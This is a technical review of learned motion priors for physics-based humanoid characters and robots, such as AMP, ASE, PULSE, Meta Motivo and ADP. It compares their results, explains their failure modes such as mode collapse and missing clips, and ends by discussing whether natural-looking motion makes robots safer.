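| Move at a commanded speed | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Move one way while facing another | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Go to a location | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Knock over a target | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.50 |

The policies trained from scratch earned higher returns than the ASE character on four of the five tasks, often by moving wildly. On the location task, the ASE character's return was a third lower. It did better on the sword task, presumably because the codes helped the search more than they limited it.

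Peng and colleagues compared the two designs in the AMP paper. They trained a low-level controller to track the same clips that AMP used, then trained high-level policies on the task reward alone. These policies learned new tasks faster than AMP did and ended with similar returns. But the low-level controller had first needed 300 million samples, as many as the longest-trained AMP policy needed in total, so the approach saves time only if several tasks share the controller. The movement was also less faithful to the clips. Because the two levels were trained separately, the high-level policy could give the controller codes unlike those it had seen in training, and some of these produced unnatural motion. An earlier remedy penalised unfamiliar codes, but Peng and colleagues object that such a penalty applies to the codes rather than to the movement itself.

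### Copying a tracking policy into codes

Adversarial training tends to lose some of the movements in a large library. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Humanoid Motion Representations for Physics-Based Control*, avoided it by starting from a policy that could already track about 40 hours of human motion. Their method, PULSE, copies that policy into a controller with codes, a process known as distillation. The main terms of the loss are

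$$\mathbb{E}\left\|\pi(s,z)-a^*\right\|^2+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(q(z\mid s,g)\,\|\,p(z\mid s)\right)$$

Here a* is the tracking policy's action and g describes the next pose in the clip. The encoder q turns that pose into a code, and the network p predicts likely codes from the body's current state alone. The KL term keeps the encoder's codes close to those predictions, so a code mostly contains the information that distinguishes this movement from other likely ones.

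For later tasks, Luo and colleagues freeze the controller and the predictor, and the high-level policy outputs an offset from the predicted code. In *Emergent Active Perception*, a later system for humanoids with fingers, this means choosing 48 numbers instead of 153 joint targets. (The full title is *Emergent Active Perception and Dexterity of Simulated Humanoids from Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025).)

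Luo and colleagues found that random codes drawn from PULSE's predictor gave long, stable and varied motion, but *A latent control model for realistic rodent motion* (2026) notes that PULSE's random motion tends to stay within whatever behaviour it began with. Tan, Xu and colleagues, in *Spherical Latent Motion Prior for Physics-Based Simulated Humanoid Control* (2026), ran 1,000 trials with random codes while studying fast combat moves. With PULSE, more and more characters fell as the trials went on, which the researchers attribute to the sparsely trained outer regions of its code space. ASE's characters stayed upright, but their motion was repetitive.

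A sphere doesn't solve the problem by itself. *AnyBody* (2026) distils a tracking policy into codes on a sphere and penalises abrupt changes between consecutive codes. It reports no loss of usability. Tan and colleagues argue that after plain distillation most directions on the sphere are meaningless, because training uses only the codes that the encoder produces. They therefore also train the controller on random codes, pulling its action towards the expert's, with a stronger pull for codes close to the encoder's. Far more characters stayed upright with their controller than with PULSE at every duration up to 30 seconds.

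### Discrete codes

Another way to avoid untrained codes is to allow only a fixed list. *Neural Categorical Priors for Physics-Based Character Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) does this for sword fighting and boxing. During tracking, the controller receives the entry in a learned codebook that is nearest to the encoder's output. A separate network then learns how likely each entry is in each state.

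This network reproduces the imbalance of the clips, so an unusual combination of punches would rarely come up. Zhu and colleagues correct for this with a round of training that rewards covering the library evenly. The high-level policy then chooses from tens to hundreds of entries, with a KL penalty for deviating from the adjusted probabilities.

A short codebook is easier to inspect than a sphere because an engineer can run every entry and watch the resulting movement. But the same entry produces different movements from different starting poses, and the order of entries also matters. Ten successive choices from 100 entries allow 10²⁰ sequences.

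Newer designs also make the list much longer through residual quantisation, which picks a coarse entry and then further entries that correct the remaining error. Four codebooks of 64 entries each give almost 17 million combinations. *Versatile Physics-based Character Control with Hybrid Latent Representation* (2025) uses residual quantisation alongside continuous codes, and *Learning Reusable Hybrid Motion Priors for Humanoid Locomotion from Motion Imitation* (2026) uses it for humanoid walking. The extra detail improves the motion but makes the entries much harder to inspect.

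### Without codes, and with diffusion

If the only task is to walk where a joystick points, the controller doesn't need codes. In *HuMBLE*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) recorded about three hours of human locomotion and trained a teacher policy to track it. They then distilled the teacher into a student that receives only the robot's own sensor readings and a commanded velocity, and must generate the arm swing and footwork from those. After further training, policies of this kind ran on two models of Boston Dynamics' Atlas and on the Unitree G1. The Atlas landed on its heel, rolled onto its toes and swung its arms in time with its steps. Neither its standard controller nor a policy trained without human data did this.

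Diffusion models put the prior in a generator of whole movement sequences. The model learns to remove noise from recorded sequences, then generates a new one by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps. To steer the model at run time, engineers adjust each partly denoised sequence towards a higher task score. A new task then needs no training, but the strength of the adjustment becomes another weight between task and style. *UniPhys* (2025) uses one diffusion model as both planner and controller. Training such a model requires recorded actions as well as poses, so the data came from a simulated character tracking motion-capture clips.

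Diffusion's repeated denoising steps take time. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) tested a diffusion planner that took about five hours to produce ten seconds of movement, though they caution that the times depend on the implementation. Its average return was 85, compared with 152 for their own method. Zhang and colleagues rejected diffusion for their robots because the repeated steps are hard to fit into a real-time controller.

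### Behavioural foundation models and human ratings

A behavioural foundation model is a controller trained on a broad motion library that can take on new tasks without further training. The one that Tirinzoni and colleagues built, Meta Motivo, learned from about 29 hours of motion capture. It needs no high-level policy, because it computes the code for a task directly from the reward:

$$z=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r(s_i)\,B(s_i)$$

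B is a network that turns a state into a list of numbers. To get a code z for "raise the left hand", the program scores a sample of stored states by how high the hand is, then averages their B values, weighted by those scores. For a state s and action a, a second network, F, predicts the return as F(s,a,z)·z, and the controller learns to choose actions that make this prediction large for every code. Finding a code and acting on it for ten seconds of simulated time took about 12 seconds.

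Without motion data, this training would not favor human movement, so Tirinzoni and colleagues add a KL penalty, with weight α, on the distance between the controller's states and those in the clips. The penalty's discriminator takes both the code and the state as input, so it can test whether a code produces the movement it should, as well as whether the movement looks human. How natural each code would be was therefore set before the controller was frozen, by an ordinary weighted trade-off of the kind in which a task reward can outweigh the motion prior.

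They compared Meta Motivo with TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which they trained from scratch for each of 45 rewards and 50 target poses. Fifty people watched pairs of clips and judged which looked more human:

| | Meta Motivo | TD3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average return on the 45 rewards | 152 | 250 |
| Judged more human-like, reward tasks | 83% | 4% |
| Success rate on the 50 poses | 48% | 98% |
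| Judged more human-like, pose tasks | 69% | 6% |

On average across tasks, Meta Motivo achieved 61% of TD3's return, and a much larger version reached 72%. On the reward tasks, the viewers thought the two methods succeeded about equally often. Much of TD3's extra return therefore came from things the viewers didn't count as doing the task better. On the pose tasks, however, Meta Motivo missed about half the targets.

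TD3 is a weak baseline for naturalness because it had neither clips nor hand-written style terms. A comparison with a well-tuned AMP policy would show more about where to put the prior. Tirinzoni and colleagues also report that Meta Motivo moves unnaturally when it falls or stands, and that it performs poorly on tasks close to the ground, which are unlike most of the clips.

### Which design is harder to escape?

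When the prior is a style reward, a policy can sacrifice style for a higher task reward. With a frozen controller, there is no style reward to trade away. If every sequence of codes decodes to acceptable movement, the best policy for any task also moves acceptably. If some sequences don't, a high-level policy trained only on the task isn't penalized for using them.

Testing the controller with random codes is a poor way to check for unwanted motions. Suppose one code in a thousand produces a violent lunge that happens to score well on the task. A test of 1,000 random codes has a 37% chance of missing it, while a policy trained on the task may find it and use it at every opportunity.

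Peng and colleagues had a version of this problem with ASE. Each code on its own gave natural movement, but the high-level policy could switch codes so abruptly that the character jittered. They fixed this by freezing the discriminator from the earlier training stage and using it as a style reward, with a weight of 0.1 against 0.9 for the task. They saw very little exploitation of the frozen discriminator, because the controller couldn't produce most of the odd movements that would fool it. Their evidence is a video comparison without measurements.

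Combining a prior in the controller with a style reward needs care. *SMPLOlympics* (2024) added an AMP reward to PULSE for simulated sports. The style reward helped in table tennis, but in free kicks it outweighed the task reward and led to undesired behaviour. The paper recommends clips that show only the movement the task calls for.

Swaminathan, Sood and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct test of how far codes alone can be relied on, in *Latent Jacobian Steer*. They took BFM-Zero, a frozen controller for the G1 that had never trained with objects, and searched in simulation for ways to make it cross a hurdle, get under a heavy shutter, and open a door while carrying a cube. At each decision, a search program tried 1,024 candidates and concentrated on the most successful. They compared three versions of the search. The first varied the code itself, a list of 256 numbers. The second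 varied a correction added straight to the joint targets, which bypasses the prior. The third, their own method, proposed a change to the joints, such as moving a hand, and calculated the change of code that came closest to producing it.

| Search over | Shutter | Hurdle | Door with cube | All tasks, with retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codes, by way of joint changes | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 30 of 30 |
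| Codes directly | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 22 of 30 |
| Joint corrections | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 30 |

Joint corrections led to the kind of solution that motion priors are meant to prevent. In the best run with corrections at the shutter, the humanoid dragged itself underneath on its torso and never stood up. Across the 65 stages that both methods completed, movement with the codes used about 40% less mechanical power than movement with the corrections and was less than half as jerky. BFM-Zero's discriminator rated the coded movement as more human-like in 57 of the 65. That rating is a little circular, since the discriminator comes from the same system as the controller, but the power and jerkiness figures don't depend on it.

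The codes alone still allowed some rougher movement. When Swaminathan and colleagues added the discriminator's score to the hurdle search, the robot crossed more calmly and used about 30% less power. The shutter results also show that how capable a restricted controller appears depends on the search method. Searching the codes directly never got the robot through on the first attempt, which could easily have been mistaken for proof that the controller couldn't do it. A better search over the same codes, with the same budget, succeeded seven times out of ten.

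Engineers can also remove the restriction by training the controller further on the new task, but *Task Tokens* (Vainshtein, Rimon and colleagues, 2025) gives little reason to do so on the tasks it tested. The study used MaskedMimic, a frozen humanoid model that takes goals as a sequence of inputs, and trained a small network to supply one extra input for each task. On reaching, walking in a set direction and steering, success rates were within about 1.3 percentage points of those from retraining the whole model. Retraining did better on striking a target, at 83% against 77%, but was so unstable on the long jump that it averaged 47%, compared with almost 100% for the frozen model. AMP reached only 5% on walking in a set direction, which is hard to reconcile with its results elsewhere and suggests a badly tuned baseline.

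Building the prior into the controller may not be enough for robots that have to obey any command. Zhang and colleagues found that distillation alone left their walking policy at risk of failing at speeds and directions that were rare in the recordings. They retrained the whole policy to follow arbitrary commands, and mixed in episodes that rewarded it for tracking the human clips. The retrained policy was about as robust as one trained without human data, but during this stage the human gait depended on a reward again.

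## Where do learned motion priors go wrong?

Most failures of learned motion priors come from the clips or the discriminator's inputs. The prior discourages movements that are missing from the clips, even if the task needs them, and it can't penalise a fault that doesn't show up in the inputs. The policy can also end up imitating only a few of the clips, or settle on a safe movement that hardly resembles any of them. Each of these problems has at least a partial remedy, but many of the remedies bring back the hand-made choices that the prior was supposed to replace. The failures are also easy to miss, because the score that trains the policy is a poor measure of its style.

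### Clips that lack what the task needs

Peng and colleagues measured the cost of missing clips on the AMP speed task, in which a simulated humanoid follows commands between 1 and 5 m/s. They trained it on three sets of clips:

| Clips | Number | Total length | Average task reward (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, jogging and running | 56 | 434 s | 0.90 |
| Running only | 47 | 204 s | 0.63 |
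| Walking only | 9 | 230 s | 0.46 |

Characters with only walking clips never reached the faster speeds, and those with only running clips couldn't match the slower ones. If the commands were evenly spread, a character that matched every command up to 1.5 m/s and stayed at 1.5 m/s for faster ones would average about 0.56. The missing gait therefore explains most of the walking-only characters' loss.

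The obvious remedy is to record the missing movement. Another is to switch off the prior where the clips are inadequate, as *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* does for running and jumping. It argues that human recordings of these gaits are limited, so a discriminator would penalise the large, fast movements the robot needs. The evidence for this is thin. The abstract reports that the selective scheme beats a uniform prior on all five gaits, but the paper shows no training run with a uniform prior. The selective scheme also uses the prior for walking, goose-stepping and stairs, so it's unclear how the two schemes would differ on those gaits. The AMP humanoid was able to run when it had clips of running, which suggests that the clips matter more than the speed of the gait.

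### Priors that depend on the situation

A complete set of clips can still give bad guidance if the discriminator always applies the whole set. Once the set includes people getting up from the floor, a deep crouch counts as recorded motion even when the robot should be walking. *Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors* (2026) therefore trains one discriminator on recoveries from falls and another on walking and running. A rule based on the robot's state selects between them during training. The discriminator for walking and running also receives the commanded speed, so when the robot should be running, it can compare the robot's motion with running clips. *Towards Adaptive Humanoid Control via Multi-Behavior Distillation and Reinforced Fine-Tuning* (2025) also uses separate discriminators and clips for locomotion and recovery. Both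 designs need someone to sort the clips, which AMP was designed to avoid.

Mo and colleagues train a network to do the sorting. It gives each clip x a relevance R between −1 and 1 for the current situation c, such as the distance and direction of a target. The clip's weight is then

$$w(c,x)=\frac{e^{\alpha R(c,x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[e^{\alpha R(c,x')}\right]}$$

where α sets how sharply the weights differ. If α is 2 and two equally common clips have relevances of 0.8 and 0.2, their weights are 1.54 and 0.46. A small extra network trains on the weighted clips and adjusts the ordinary discriminator's output. The relevance scores come from the policy's own practice: when a movement turns out better than expected in some situation, it becomes a positive example for that situation. A second loss keeps the scores tied to the real clips.

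Early in training, walking clips had high weights in every situation. By the end, walking clips had higher weights when the target was nearby and in front, and fast-running clips did when it was distant. The gains in task return over plain AMP ranged from 8% for dodging a ball to 64% for following a path.

The same researchers also unbalanced the set of clips by copying every walking clip up to 100 times. Plain AMP's return on the target-reaching task fell by up to 11.5%, while the context-aware version's fell by at most 2.8%. If the clips have the lengths listed in the 2021 paper, 100 copies raise walking's share of the recorded time from about half to 99%. AMP's loss is small for such a large change, and much smaller than its loss on the speed task when the clips included no running. The tasks differ, but a movement that is rare in the clips seems far more useful than one that is absent.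 Mo and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't supply behaviour missing from the clips either. They didn't evaluate motion quality directly, and because the relevance scores depend partly on what earned reward, some of the gain may come from a looser standard of style.

### Copying a few clips and ignoring the rest

A policy can also ignore movements that the clips do contain. This is mode collapse, a familiar problem in adversarial image generation, where a network keeps producing the same few convincing pictures. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that AMP is prone to it when the set of clips is large and varied, and that the policy may ignore the movements that best suit the task.

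An ideal discriminator would discourage this. Suppose the clips contain N equally common movements and the policy makes only one of them. Its frequency is 1/N in the clips and 1 in the policy's motion, so by the formula for AMP's ideal reward the policy earns

$$1-\left(\frac{N}{N+1}\right)^2$$

This is 0.56 for two movements and 0.17 for ten, compared with 0.75 for reproducing the whole set. A movement the policy has been neglecting would earn nearly 1. The incentive therefore favors reproducing the whole set, and collapse has to come from the search or from the real discriminator. A policy that walks well may have to make many clumsy, low-scoring attempts before it can do a cartwheel. *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (Li, Hutter and Krause, 2025), a survey of both families of methods, points out that a real discriminator may also treat resemblance to one example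 as resemblance to the whole set.

Collapse can also happen within a single clip. *Learning Agile Skills via Adversarial Imitation of Rough Partial Demonstrations* (2022) describes a policy that repeats only the part of the reference motion that scores well. To counter this, the paper uses a Wasserstein loss, which is based on how far one distribution would have to move to match the other and still gives a useful signal when the discriminator is very accurate. It also feeds the discriminator several consecutive transitions instead of one. A robot that repeats the same safe step can produce a good pair of frames, but it can't as easily produce a good longer sequence.

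Codes also help against collapse, because a controller like ASE, which is trained to make each code recognisable from its movements, has to produce many different ones. Sorting the clips into classes helps too, because a policy that must perform every class can collapse only within a class.

To tell whether a policy has collapsed, one has to measure coverage. *PADL* (2023), a system that steers characters with written instructions, counts the share of a clip's frames that the policy comes close to, for a range of definitions of "close". *MaskAdapt* (2026) matches the policy's motion to frames in the reference and computes how evenly the visits are spread. The measure is an entropy scaled to lie between 0, when all visits go to one frame, and 1, when they are spread evenly:

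$$H=-\frac{1}{\ln N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i\ln p_i$$

Here p_i is the share of visits to frame i and N is the number of frames. AMP scored 0.91, the highest value in the comparison. With 1,000 frames, a policy that visited only about 550 of them, all equally often, would get the same score. Adversarial training therefore risks collapse, but AMP can avoid most of it.

### Shuffling forwards instead of flipping

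AMP's failure on the front flip has a different cause. Peng and colleagues gave the character a single 1.65-second clip and no task, so it had nothing else to copy. Instead of flipping, it learned to shuffle forwards without falling. Its joints were on average 42.5 cm from their recorded positions, compared with 27.8 cm for a policy trained by tracking, the worst of that method's 20 results.

Shuffling is a local optimum because every small change lowers the return, even though a very different movement would be much better. Suppose that shuffling earns a style reward of 0.2 per step and can go on indefinitely, while an early attempt at a flip earns 0.7 per step for 20 steps before the character lands badly and the episode ends. With a discount factor of 0.99, the shuffle has a return of 20 and the attempt about 13. A complete flip with a safe landing would have a higher return than either,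 but the policy has to fail many times to learn one.

Ending the episode when the pose strays from the clip would penalize shuffling as much as falling, but AMP can't do this because it has no current frame to compare the pose with. Starting from random poses, some of them in mid-air, was enough for AMP to learn the backflip and the sideflip but not the front flip. For a single acrobatic clip, a tracking reward is probably the best remedy. Combining tracking and adversarial rewards may also help. *Generalized Animal Imitator* (2023), which trains a four-legged robot on many animal motions, adds tracking terms for joints and feet to the adversarial reward and credits them with helping keep training stable.

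### Faults that the discriminator's inputs leave out

A discriminator can penalise only differences that appear in its inputs. When Peng and colleagues removed joint and body speeds from the inputs, a character that was supposed to roll along the ground held a fixed pose on the ground. The inputs still included two consecutive poses, which imply the speeds, but the poses are only a thirtieth of a second apart, so a joint turning at 3 radians per second moves 0.1 radians between them. A character frozen mid-roll therefore produces nearly the same inputs as a rolling one, and the network may not detect the difference. Adding the speeds as separate inputs made the difference easy to detect and solved the problem.

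Li and colleagues use this kind of result to dispute the common belief that adversarial methods need no hand-crafted features. Someone has to choose the discriminator's inputs, much as the designer of a tracking reward chooses its terms. With too few inputs, the discriminator can miss faults in the motion, while too many let it use irrelevant details to tell the policy's motion from the demonstrations. Inputs with larger numerical values also influence the network more, so the choice of units affects how much each input counts.

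AMP's usual inputs describe positions and speeds but leave out forces. *Guiding Energy-Efficient Locomotion through Impact Mitigation Rewards* (2025) notes that a policy can therefore copy how an animal's gait looks without copying its passive dynamics, meaning the way the body's own mechanics soften each landing. To address this, the paper adds a reward for softening impacts.

### A prior on momentum and contact

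Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ADP* (short for adversarial dynamics priors), put the missing physics into the discriminator itself. Motion capture contains no forces, so they generated reference data by optimisation, using a simplified robot that consists of one rigid body and two feet. Its motion obeys

$$m\,\ddot p=m\,g+\sum_i f_i,\qquad \dot L=\sum_i (p_i-p)\times f_i$$

where m is the mass, p the centre of mass, g the acceleration of gravity, L the angular momentum, and f_i the force on foot i at position p_i. For each commanded speed, the program looked for a motion that follows the command with little angular momentum and small contact forces. The forces had to stay within the limits of friction, and the researchers set in advance when each foot would touch the ground.

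The discriminator receives the velocity of the centre of mass, the angular momentum, the force on each foot and whether each foot is in contact. It also receives the command and the robot's error in following it, but does not receive joint angles. It scores windows of eight time steps, using AMP's loss and reward formula.

To test recovery, Lee and colleagues instantaneously changed the velocity of a simulated Unitree G1 by 3 m/s, from four directions. The AMP baseline used the same optimised trajectories, converted into full-body motion.

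| Training | Stayed upright | Recovery time | Speed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 5.5% | 10.52 s | 2.89 m/s |
| Direct reward for matching the same features | 14.1% | 9.73 s | 2.68 m/s |
| AMP | 73.4% | 4.76 s | 1.30 m/s |
| ADP | 91.4% | 2.48 s | 0.84 m/s |
| ADP without contact forces | 82.0% | 3.32 s | 1.06 m/s |
| ADP without angular momentum | 45.3% | 6.74 s | 1.92 m/s |
| ADP without foot contacts | 30.5% | 8.82 s | 2.36 m/s |

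ADP cut the robot's fall rate from 27% to 9%. The recovery times include a fixed penalty for each fall, so they partly measure falls too. The largest push the robot survived at least 80% of the time rose from 99 to 115.5 newton-seconds, one step in the series of pushes tested.

The forces account for little of ADP's advantage over AMP. ADP still did better than AMP without them, but removing the simple record of which foot is on the ground made it much worse. The result also depends heavily on the length of the window, so an engineer who adopts the idea should expect to tune it. The robot stayed upright 28% of the time with a window of one step, 49% with four and 34% with sixteen, all well below AMP. AMP's discriminator received only joint poses, joint speeds and limb positions, so the command and the tracking error may also have contributed to ADP's advantage.

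A separate measurement helps explain why the new inputs are useful. After a sideways push, half of the disturbance showed up in the dynamics features within 20 milliseconds, but took 160 milliseconds to show up in the joints. However, ADP's inputs don't indicate whether the robot's posture looks natural, so Lee and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of prior. They haven't compared ADP with an AMP policy trained on good human recordings, and they demonstrated ADP on the real robot without taking measurements.

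### Flawed clips

Clips can also contain errors, such as the retargeting errors that can ruin a tracking policy. These are likely to cause a different problem when a discriminator scores the robot's motion. If an ankle in the clips bends further than the robot's ankle can, the discriminator can distinguish the clips from the robot's motion by that angle alone. It may then give the robot low scores however good the rest of its movement is.

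Small flaws in the demonstrations matter less. *Learning Agile Skills via Adversarial Imitation of Rough Partial Demonstrations* uses reference motions recorded while people move the robot's body through the air by hand, with its motors off. These recordings can still serve as references even though they show only where the body should go and nothing useful about the legs. Li and colleagues caution that tolerating such flaws often means losing fine detail.

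The best remedy is to check the clips before training, starting with the retargeting. Cao and Sadigh (2021), in *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations from Agents with Varying Dynamics*, automate this check when demonstrations come from a different body or an unskilled demonstrator. They train a network to find the action that would take the robot from one recorded state to the next, use it to replay each demonstration on the simulated robot, and measure how far the replay drifts from the original. The feasibility score is 1 for a small drift and 0 for a large one. They combine it with a score for how well the demonstration does the task, adjusted so that an easy starting point doesn't count as skill. They then train more often on demonstrations that score well on both. Policies trained this way earned higher returns in four simulated environments and on a real robot arm. The method requires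 a measure of how well each demonstration did the task, which makes it less suitable for clips that show only a style.

Flawed clips also distort test results, because failing to track a physically impossible motion doesn't indicate a fault in the policy. *Athena-WBC* (2026), which studies the clips that humanoid tracking policies fail to learn, therefore analyses clips with severe recording faults or impossible motion separately from controller failures.

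### Priors without an adversary

In adversarial training, the discriminator gives little guidance to a policy whose motion is still far from the demonstration clips. Li and colleagues call this saturation and consider it worst on hard problems such as rough terrain. A gradient penalty makes training steadier, and a Wasserstein loss preserves more of the discriminator's signal. Several recent methods avoid adversarial training altogether.

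Mu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SMP*, train a diffusion model on the clips and then freeze it. To score a movement, their program adds random noise to it and asks the model to predict the noise. The model does this well for movements like those in the clips. The reward is

$$r=\exp\left(-\kappa\,\bar e\right)$$

where ē is the average prediction error over several noise levels, each scaled to its typical size, and κ sets how quickly the reward falls. The reward doesn't shift during training, and one model can serve many tasks. In the experiments by Mo and colleagues, this prior gave higher task returns than AMP on four of five tasks, including 496 against 299 on steering. On reaching a target it was slightly lower, at 376 against 408. Those figures concern the task and not the quality of the movement.

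*Flow-Matched Motion Priors* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses optimal transport to pair the robot's recent movements with recorded ones so that the total distance between the pairs is small. The reward rises along the path from the robot's movement to the recorded one, so even a movement far from the recordings gets a signal about which way to change. A simpler version rewards closeness to the average of the matching recordings, but that average can be misleading. For example, averaging a stride with the left leg forward and one with the right leg forward gives a body with its legs together.

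Using seven seconds of recorded walking and no task reward, the method taught a simulated G1 to walk at 0.73 m/s when episodes began in poses from the clip. When they began in the robot's default standing pose, it walked at 0.34 m/s and fell 129 times in 1,024 test episodes. Without training on the intermediate points of the path, it fell 243 times. Starting far from the clips still hurt performance, though each result comes from a single training run.

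*Predictive Style Matching* (Nedelchev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues, 2026) replaces the discriminator with a predictor, a network trained on human walking to predict the rest of the body from the legs. The predictor takes the last half-second of leg and body motion and the commanded path, and outputs 17 joint angles for the waist and arms and eight properties of the gait, such as step length and width. It trains for about an hour and is then frozen. While the policy trains, the predictor supplies a target at every step, and the policy earns a reward for matching it. This style reward starts only after the robot has learned to balance.

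The target depends on what the legs are doing and not on a clock. If a shove makes the robot take a wide step, the predictor supplies arm positions to go with a wide step. A tracking reward would keep asking for the pose in the clip. Nedelchev and colleagues compared both methods with ordinary training on a simulated G1:

| Training | Upper-body error | Gait error | Falls when pushed | Recovery time |
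|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 2.41 | 0.81 | 4.1% | about 0.9 s |
| Predictive style matching | 0.31 | 0.21 | 4.4% | about 0.9 s |
| Tracking a clip | lowest | lowest | 21.5% | 1.80 s |

The predictor removed most of the style error without making the robot noticeably easier to knock over. Tracking matched the clips most closely, but the robot fell about five times as often. The gap was widest for sideways pushes, where recovering takes the body furthest from the clip. The tracking baseline used a separate policy for each clip, so a tracker trained on a large library might do better. The study includes no AMP policy, so it doesn't show whether the predictor improves on a discriminator. It also covers only walking on flat ground. With this method, the robot's style can't be better than the predictor's.

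### Measuring style without the discriminator

Training produces a style score at every step, but reporting that score as a measure of style is circular, because the policy was trained to raise it. The score's meaning also depends on the discriminator. In AMP, an untrained discriminator that outputs roughly 0 for everything gives a character flailing on the floor a score of 0.75, the same score an ideal discriminator gives a perfect imitation.

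The training logs of *Generalized Animal Imitator* show the problem. Over the first 1,000 rounds, the average adversarial reward fell rapidly while the robot's joint-tracking score rose. The robot was getting better at imitation, but the discriminator was improving faster, so anyone judging by the adversarial reward would have concluded that the movement was getting worse.

It is better to use a measure that doesn't depend on the discriminator, such as the time-aligned joint error Peng and colleagues used to compare AMP with tracking. They cite earlier studies in which this kind of error agreed better with people's sense of how similar two motions are. The failed front flip showed up in this measure. But it doesn't penalize timing errors, so a roll in slow motion could score well. It also requires a clip of what the character should be doing, which many tasks don't have.

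For that reason, Zou and colleagues also measure forward speed, falls, and how far the hips, knees and ankles swing within each second compared with the recording. A robot that stands still in a lifelike pose scores close to zero on joint swing. Energy use is another common measure, but Li and colleagues warn that it often depends more on the clips than on the method.

Tests with human viewers are rare. Tirinzoni and colleagues ran one that compared Meta Motivo with a policy trained without motion data. Viewers could evidently tell which of the two had learned from human motion, but the test doesn't show whether they would notice the differences that pose errors and style scores measure between AMP, tracking and the newer priors.

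## Does moving like the demonstrator limit what an agent does?

A motion prior limits how an agent moves but has little effect on which goals it pursues. AMP's discriminator receives two consecutive frames of body motion and no information about the goal, so it can give a high style reward to every step of a walk to the wrong place. Moving naturally probably does make a robot somewhat safer to be near. Richer priors could cover more of an agent's behaviour, but they need information that motion clips usually lack, such as the demonstrator's surroundings and goal.

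### Walking to a target and punching it

In one of the AMP experiments, a simulated humanoid had to reach a target and strike it. Peng and colleagues supplied 15 clips of nine people, about four minutes in total. Each clip showed either walking or punching, never both. The character still learned to walk up to the target and punch it, and earned 73% of the maximum task reward.

The order of the movements came from the task reward:

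$$r^G=\begin{cases}1 & \text{once the character has hit the target}\\ 0.3+0.3\,r^{\text{near}} & \text{within 1.375 m of it}\\ 0.3\,r^{\text{far}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The term r^far rewards walking towards the target. The term r^near rewards bringing the hand close to the target and moving the hand towards it, with the reward for speed reaching its maximum at 1.5 m/s. Both terms are at most 1, so the character receives up to 0.3 per step at a distance, up to 0.6 within range and 1 for every step after the hit.

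No clip shows the movement that joins the walk to the punch, so the style reward should discourage it, but the loss is small. Suppose the movement takes ten steps, a third of a second, and an ideal discriminator gives each step a style reward of 0 instead of the 0.75 for matching the clips. With a style weight of 0.5, the character loses 3.75 in total. If it stands within range with its hand still and half a metre from the target, its task reward is 0.34 per step, and a hit raises that to 1. With a task weight of 0.5, the hit adds 0.33 per step and makes up the loss within 12 steps, or 0.4 seconds.

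None of these numbers depends on what the target is. If it were a person, the discriminator would receive the same inputs and the character would earn the same style reward.

Peng and colleagues also reused the 56 clips from the speed task for two other tasks, going to a location and dribbling a football to one. The character earned 78% of the maximum on dribbling, although the clips only showed people walking, jogging and running. With the single clip of a zombie walk, it still earned 60%. This flexibility is the method's main attraction for animators, who don't have to record every task in every style. It also means the clips place few limits on the purpose or order of the character's actions.

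### What missing clips prevent

The clips do limit the character's range of movements. In another experiment, Peng and colleagues used three sets of clips to train the character to walk in a commanded direction while raising its right hand to a commanded height. No clip showed both movements at once.

| Clips | Walking reward (maximum 1) | Waving reward (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Walking only | 0.95 | 0.31 |
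| Waving only | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The character tended to ignore the waving when it was trained with only walking clips. Training with both sets of clips let it walk and wave at the same time, though its movements could look unnatural when it had to raise its hand high.

A designer who doesn't want a robot to punch could therefore leave out the punching clips. This might work for harm that requires a distinctive movement, but the robot could still learn a crude version of the movement if the task rewarded it. The waving-only character had no walking clips, yet it learned to shuffle around clumsily because the task rewarded it for moving around. A lot of harm also requires no special movement. A robot can push someone off a platform by walking forwards, and no designer would leave out the walking clips.

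### What a natural manner contributes to safety

How a robot moves still affects its safety. The A1 robot dog used less energy when trained with a learned style reward than with hand-written rules. When trained with neither, it learned to pound its feet on the ground. A robot that lands softly and keeps its arms under control will probably do less damage when it bumps into someone.

Movement that people can anticipate may also help them keep out of the way. Han and colleagues call natural gaits "essential for safe and predictable coexistence with people", but they assume this, and their experiments are about crossing terrain. A reasonable argument for it is that the AMP character slows down before a sharp turn and leans into it, as the people in the clips presumably did, so a bystander used to watching people would get some warning.

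The same familiarity could mislead bystanders. A person who slows down near you has usually seen you, but an AMP character that slows down may only be about to turn. Its discriminator receives no information about bystanders, so it can't reward the character for detecting them. A bystander might reasonably step in front of a robot that hadn't detected them.

The fifty people who compared Meta Motivo with an ordinary policy judged how human the movement looked, but a movement can look human without showing where the robot will step next. A more direct test of predictability would film several robots that differ only in their motion prior, stop each video just before the robot turns, and ask viewers where it will go next. Even a good result would cover only about the next second, and viewers who can predict a robot's next step may still not know its destination or why it is going there.

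### Longer windows and features of the surroundings

If two frames are too few to show what an agent is doing, the discriminator could be given more. ADP, the prior on momentum and contact, already uses eight time steps, but these show only part of a stride. The window would have to last several seconds to cover a walk to a target and the punch at the end.

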